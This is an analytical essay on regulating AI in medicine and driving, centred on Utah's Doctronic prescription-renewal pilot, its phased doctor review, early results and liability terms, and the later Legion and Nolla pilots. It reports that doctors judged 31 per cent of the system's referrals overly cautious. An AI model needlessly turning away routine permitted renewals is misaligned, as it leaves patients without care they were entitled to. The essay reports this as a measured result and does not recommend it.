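UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, uses a model of a competent and careful driver as a benchmark. In situations such as another car cutting in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If that driver could have avoided the collision, the system is expected to avoid it too. Approval also includes an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, track tests and a drive on public roads. A UN working group has since drafted wider rules for automated driving, which add a safety case and monitoring in service.

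A model like this turns a vague phrase into a competency that a tester can measure. But it works only for conflicts that someone has modelled, and reaction time matters less in a case like the Cruise accident, where the car's worst mistake came after the collision. A British or UN approval therefore needs a record of use as much as a Californian permit does, though a fixed number of miles driven beforehand doesn't count as that record under the British or UN approach.

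### Doctronic's three phases in Utah

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

Under the waiver, which is not quite a licence, the state agrees not to enforce certain rules against one company for 12 months. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Most holders of a federal licence would get written notice and a chance to fix the problem first. For an untested system, the weaker protection is probably an advantage, because officials can stop the pilot without having to prove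 a violation.

A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs the label on her old prescription. The system checks the details against a national database of prescriptions. It asks her whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness or any blood tests she was due. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor. It can renew about 190 drugs, from antihistamines to blood thinners, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

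Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

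Published accounts of the first phase differ. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, describes it as the first 250 renewals of each drug class, not the first 250 patients. The state later changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now moves to the second phase separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

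The change is mostly an improvement. A mixed group of 250 patients might include 100 people on blood pressure pills and two on blood thinners, and two cases are too few to justify letting the system handle blood thinners alone. If the groups follow the nine or so classes on the drug list, doctors will check more than 2,000 renewals in advance instead of a few hundred. The change also resembles how hospitals give residents independence one task at a time.

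Because the pilot counts prescriptions instead of patients, a count of 250 heart prescriptions could contain far fewer than 250 independent cases. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

The agreement names benchmarks for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The company also did not have to pass a test of renewing prescriptions before it started. Its application cited more than 14 million chats with the public, but that accumulated exposure was to a different task. It also cited its own team's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan was consistent with the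 doctor's in 99.2 per cent. Urgent-care diagnosis has little in common with the checks needed for a renewal, such as noticing that a patient's kidneys no longer tolerate a pill she has taken for years.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors accepted 91 per cent of the recommended renewals at once. They wanted more information on the other 9 per cent, and a second doctor reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

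The 97 per cent figure is biased in the system's favour, because only the renewals that the first doctor had queried went to a second one. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If doctors queried 9 per cent of renewals at random, two would query the same renewal less than 1 per cent of the time, and the published figure would be above 99 per cent. Two doctors queried about 3 per cent of renewals, so some of those renewals probably did have something wrong with them.

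Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that there were no serious safety incidents in the pilot's first three months and that Doctronic rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. That is a respectable result for a new system, though the sample was small.

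The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which profits if the system advances. The state has started an independent review, which should help with this conflict of interest but will help less with incomplete patient information. The reviewers judged each renewal from the information the system had collected, so if it failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the file would still look complete. In the Nigerian study of AI advice, doctors who saw only the paperwork approved of changes that doctors who had met the patients did not. Telephoning a random sample of patients and taking their histories again would be a better check.

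Doctors considered 31 per cent of the referrals overly cautious, or about one in eleven of all requests. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* quotes the state office as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would be a sensible use of the results, but it would also change the system whose cases the state is counting, in the direction most likely to cause harm. The agreement does not restart the count after such a change.

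### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learnt of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without that judgement may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

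The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that in the first phase a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so patients already get the normal standard of care. This is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's concern about later phases, when the pharmacy will fill prescriptions that no doctor has seen.

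Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a longer analysis, *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Its main argument is that ordinary renewals are less careful than the board implies. Busy practices often have a covering doctor approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The memo acknowledges the weakness of this comparison. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Missing records also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients mostly have, because the right dose may depend on how the patient's kidneys or blood pressure have changed.

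The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or give the patient a free video appointment. It rejected this because about a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular doctor, and the service might help these people most. It recommended instead that the system offer both options and record why a patient declines. Those reasons should be useful, but a patient who has no record and declines the appointment can still get a drug renewed.

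Neither side had a figure for how often ordinary renewals harm someone, which would have helped most. Waymo's crash record is persuasive partly because it comes with a human benchmark. Doctronic's agreement requires no comparison group, so even an accurate count of the system's errors will not show whether patients would have been better off with their usual practice. The possible benefits are just as uncertain. The memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines, but easier renewals can help only those who stop because a refill is hard to get.

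The most specific safety improvements came from experts who read the drug list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had questioned several drugs, and the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and has since done so. For blood thinners, it proposed having the system ask patients about signs of bleeding before every refill and having patients see a doctor after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it wanted a recent blood test on file. Counting 250 patients would probably not have revealed any of these dangers, since few of them would have taken flecainide and a bleed might have occurred months later in another hospital.

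Officials and the board have since formed a joint working group, which also reviews new proposals. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 doctors and medical students, urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its first term ended in October 2026, and it could continue only with a new decision by the state.

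### Stages with numbers attached

Utah's newer agreements set pass marks. One covers Legion Health's system, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, clinicians must review the first 250 requests before renewal, and the system must agree with them on more than 98 per cent. Clinicians review the next 1,000 after renewal, and the threshold rises to 99 per cent.

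A threshold like this is harder to dispute than an unspecified benchmark. Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases. If clinicians' true agreement rate were only 97 per cent, the company would have about a 13 per cent chance of passing by luck, which is tolerable for a first stage.

The 98 per cent threshold may be higher than the rate at which doctors agree. Doctronic's reviewers initially accepted 91 per cent of its renewals, and the state regards the remainder as normal disagreement between doctors. Legion covers a narrower group of drugs, so its reviewers may agree more easily. But if conscientious reviewers would query one case in 20, a company can reach 98 per cent only by finding less demanding reviewers. A better test would measure how often two doctors disagree on the same cases and require the system to do no worse, with a separate and much stricter limit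 on dangerous errors.

Nolla Health's pilot, which Utah approved in October 2026, goes beyond renewals by letting an AI system diagnose acne and write a first prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The physician then reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and checks a sample from then on.

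Nolla's scope is much narrower than Doctronic's. The system can prescribe only a few creams and gels, and it must turn away anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires two independent doctors to approve each early prescription. To advance, the system needs at least 95 per cent agreement and must not have missed any "hard stop", meaning a case it should have refused or referred. These two requirements separate dangerous errors from ordinary differences of opinion.

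If doctors find no serious error at any stage, the rule of three gives these limits:

| Point reached | Clean cases | 95% upper limit on serious errors | Chance of having seen an error that affects one patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, end of advance review | 100 | 3% | 10% |
| Doctronic (original rule), end of advance review | 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| Nolla, end of full review | 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
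| Doctronic (original rule), end of full review | 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

A limit of 3 per cent may be acceptable for acne cream, since most mistakes would cause sore skin and the patient can stop using the cream, but even 1.2 per cent would be far too high for blood thinners, where a wrong renewal can kill. The figures are also accurate only if the reviewing doctor notices every error.

Reviewing larger samples would not take very long. At five minutes a case, one doctor could review the 3,000 clean cases needed to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 in about six weeks. Finding enough patients would probably take longer than reviewing their cases, especially for less common drugs.

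Later monitoring can find some of the errors that the early stages miss, but reviewing a small random sample finds them slowly. Suppose Doctronic's system renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious error in ten of them. Reviewing 5 per cent of renewals at random would give a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of those errors each month, and reviewing 10 per cent would give a 65 per cent chance. Doctors could find more of the serious errors with the same effort by checking every blood thinner renewal and fewer antihistamine renewals.

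### Licensing an AI system like a doctor

Bressman and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing temporary waivers with a permanent system modelled on the licensing of clinicians. Vokinger and colleagues (2025) and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) have also drawn on the way clinicians are trained and licensed. Utah lists four possible long-term models, including a similar one it calls "physician licensure". Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards.

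Such a licence would need some equivalent of a doctor's examination, supervised training, scope of practice, renewal and discipline. Existing exams carry over least well, because a model can pass a medical licensing exam and still fail at things nobody thinks to test in a doctor. Utah plans to have outside evaluators examine new proposals before approval. This review could become a proper competency test if the evaluators design the test cases around the task.

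The supervised phase is useful, but "residency" is a misleading name for it. Residents learn during their years in hospital, which also provide a sample of their work to judge. A fixed model does not learn, so its supervised phase provides only the sample. The phase should end when that sample is large and varied enough, which might take two weeks for a common drug and two years for a rare one. Several doctors should share the reviewing, as they do with residents.

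A doctor's licence is a poor model for the scope of an AI licence. In most American states it legally permits a doctor to practise any branch of medicine, and the public relies on her judgement, her employer and specialist certification to keep her within her abilities. A licence that broad would be reckless for a general-purpose chatbot. Utah's agreements instead cover one named company, one product and one set of tasks, but assessing each one separately creates a heavy workload. The state has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals, and a general model that could do 200 clinical tasks might need 200 separate decisions. Bressman and colleagues raise this kind of problem as an objection to treating AI as a series of narrow devices, but it also applies to a licence with a carefully limited scope.

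Doctors renew their licences at fixed intervals, usually after some continuing education. Utah's agreements also expire after 12 months, with up to two extensions. For software, a new version is usually a better reason for reassessment than the passage of time. An authority might still want to reassess it on a regular schedule, because drugs, guidelines and patients change even when the software doesn't.

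### Discipline and liability

Disciplining software is in some ways easier than disciplining a doctor. If Nolla's system is involved in a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. Nobody has to hold a hearing or worry about ending someone's career. But a suspension affects every patient at once, and the threat of losing a licence can't deter a model, so any deterrent has to work on the company and the people in it.

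A licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription in Utah's pilots, and the state's public guidance describes these doctors as responsible and still subject to the usual licensing standards. The Doctronic agreement is less strict, because the state agrees not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the system handled. That is fair to the doctor, who may never have seen the patient, but it makes the name on the prescription a weaker safeguard than it appears.

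Patients can still sue, but the office's May memo found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

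### Doctors' work or a medical product?

Utah's medical board rejects the idea that software could hold this kind of authority and considers overseeing refills a task for licensed practitioners. That position fits another model on the state's list, "collaborative practice", in which AI works under a physician's oversight. This model keeps a responsible person in charge and may be right for complicated patients. For routine renewals, its value depends on whether the doctor keeps reading the recommendations carefully.

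Others would treat the system as a medical product and leave the decision to the FDA. Software is more like a device than a colleague because it has no general education or professional conscience, its maker can change it overnight, and identical copies behave the same way in every state. A national regulator also has more technical staff than a state office and can require proper trials before allowing general use.

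Trials would still require exposure. Suppose ordinary renewals cause a serious error once in 1,000 cases, and a regulator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a system that causes twice as many. A randomised trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group, or 47,000 altogether, far more than the 1,250 in Doctronic's first two phases. The trial would provide the human comparison that Utah's pilots lack, but the company would have to keep the system unchanged until the trial ended.

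Licensing and product regulation can be combined, as in Utah's licensing model, which gives the FDA the first assessment. Licensing seems better suited to deciding how much independence a system should have in a particular clinic, and product regulation to establishing what a given version can do, since that doesn't vary from state to state.

Doctronic has already talked to regulators in Arizona, and Texas and Wyoming have waiver programmes similar to Utah's. If all 50 states asked for their own 250 patients and ignored each other's results, each would have an upper limit of 1.2 per cent. If they reviewed the same version in the same way and shared the results, 12,500 clean cases would lower the limit to about one in 4,000.
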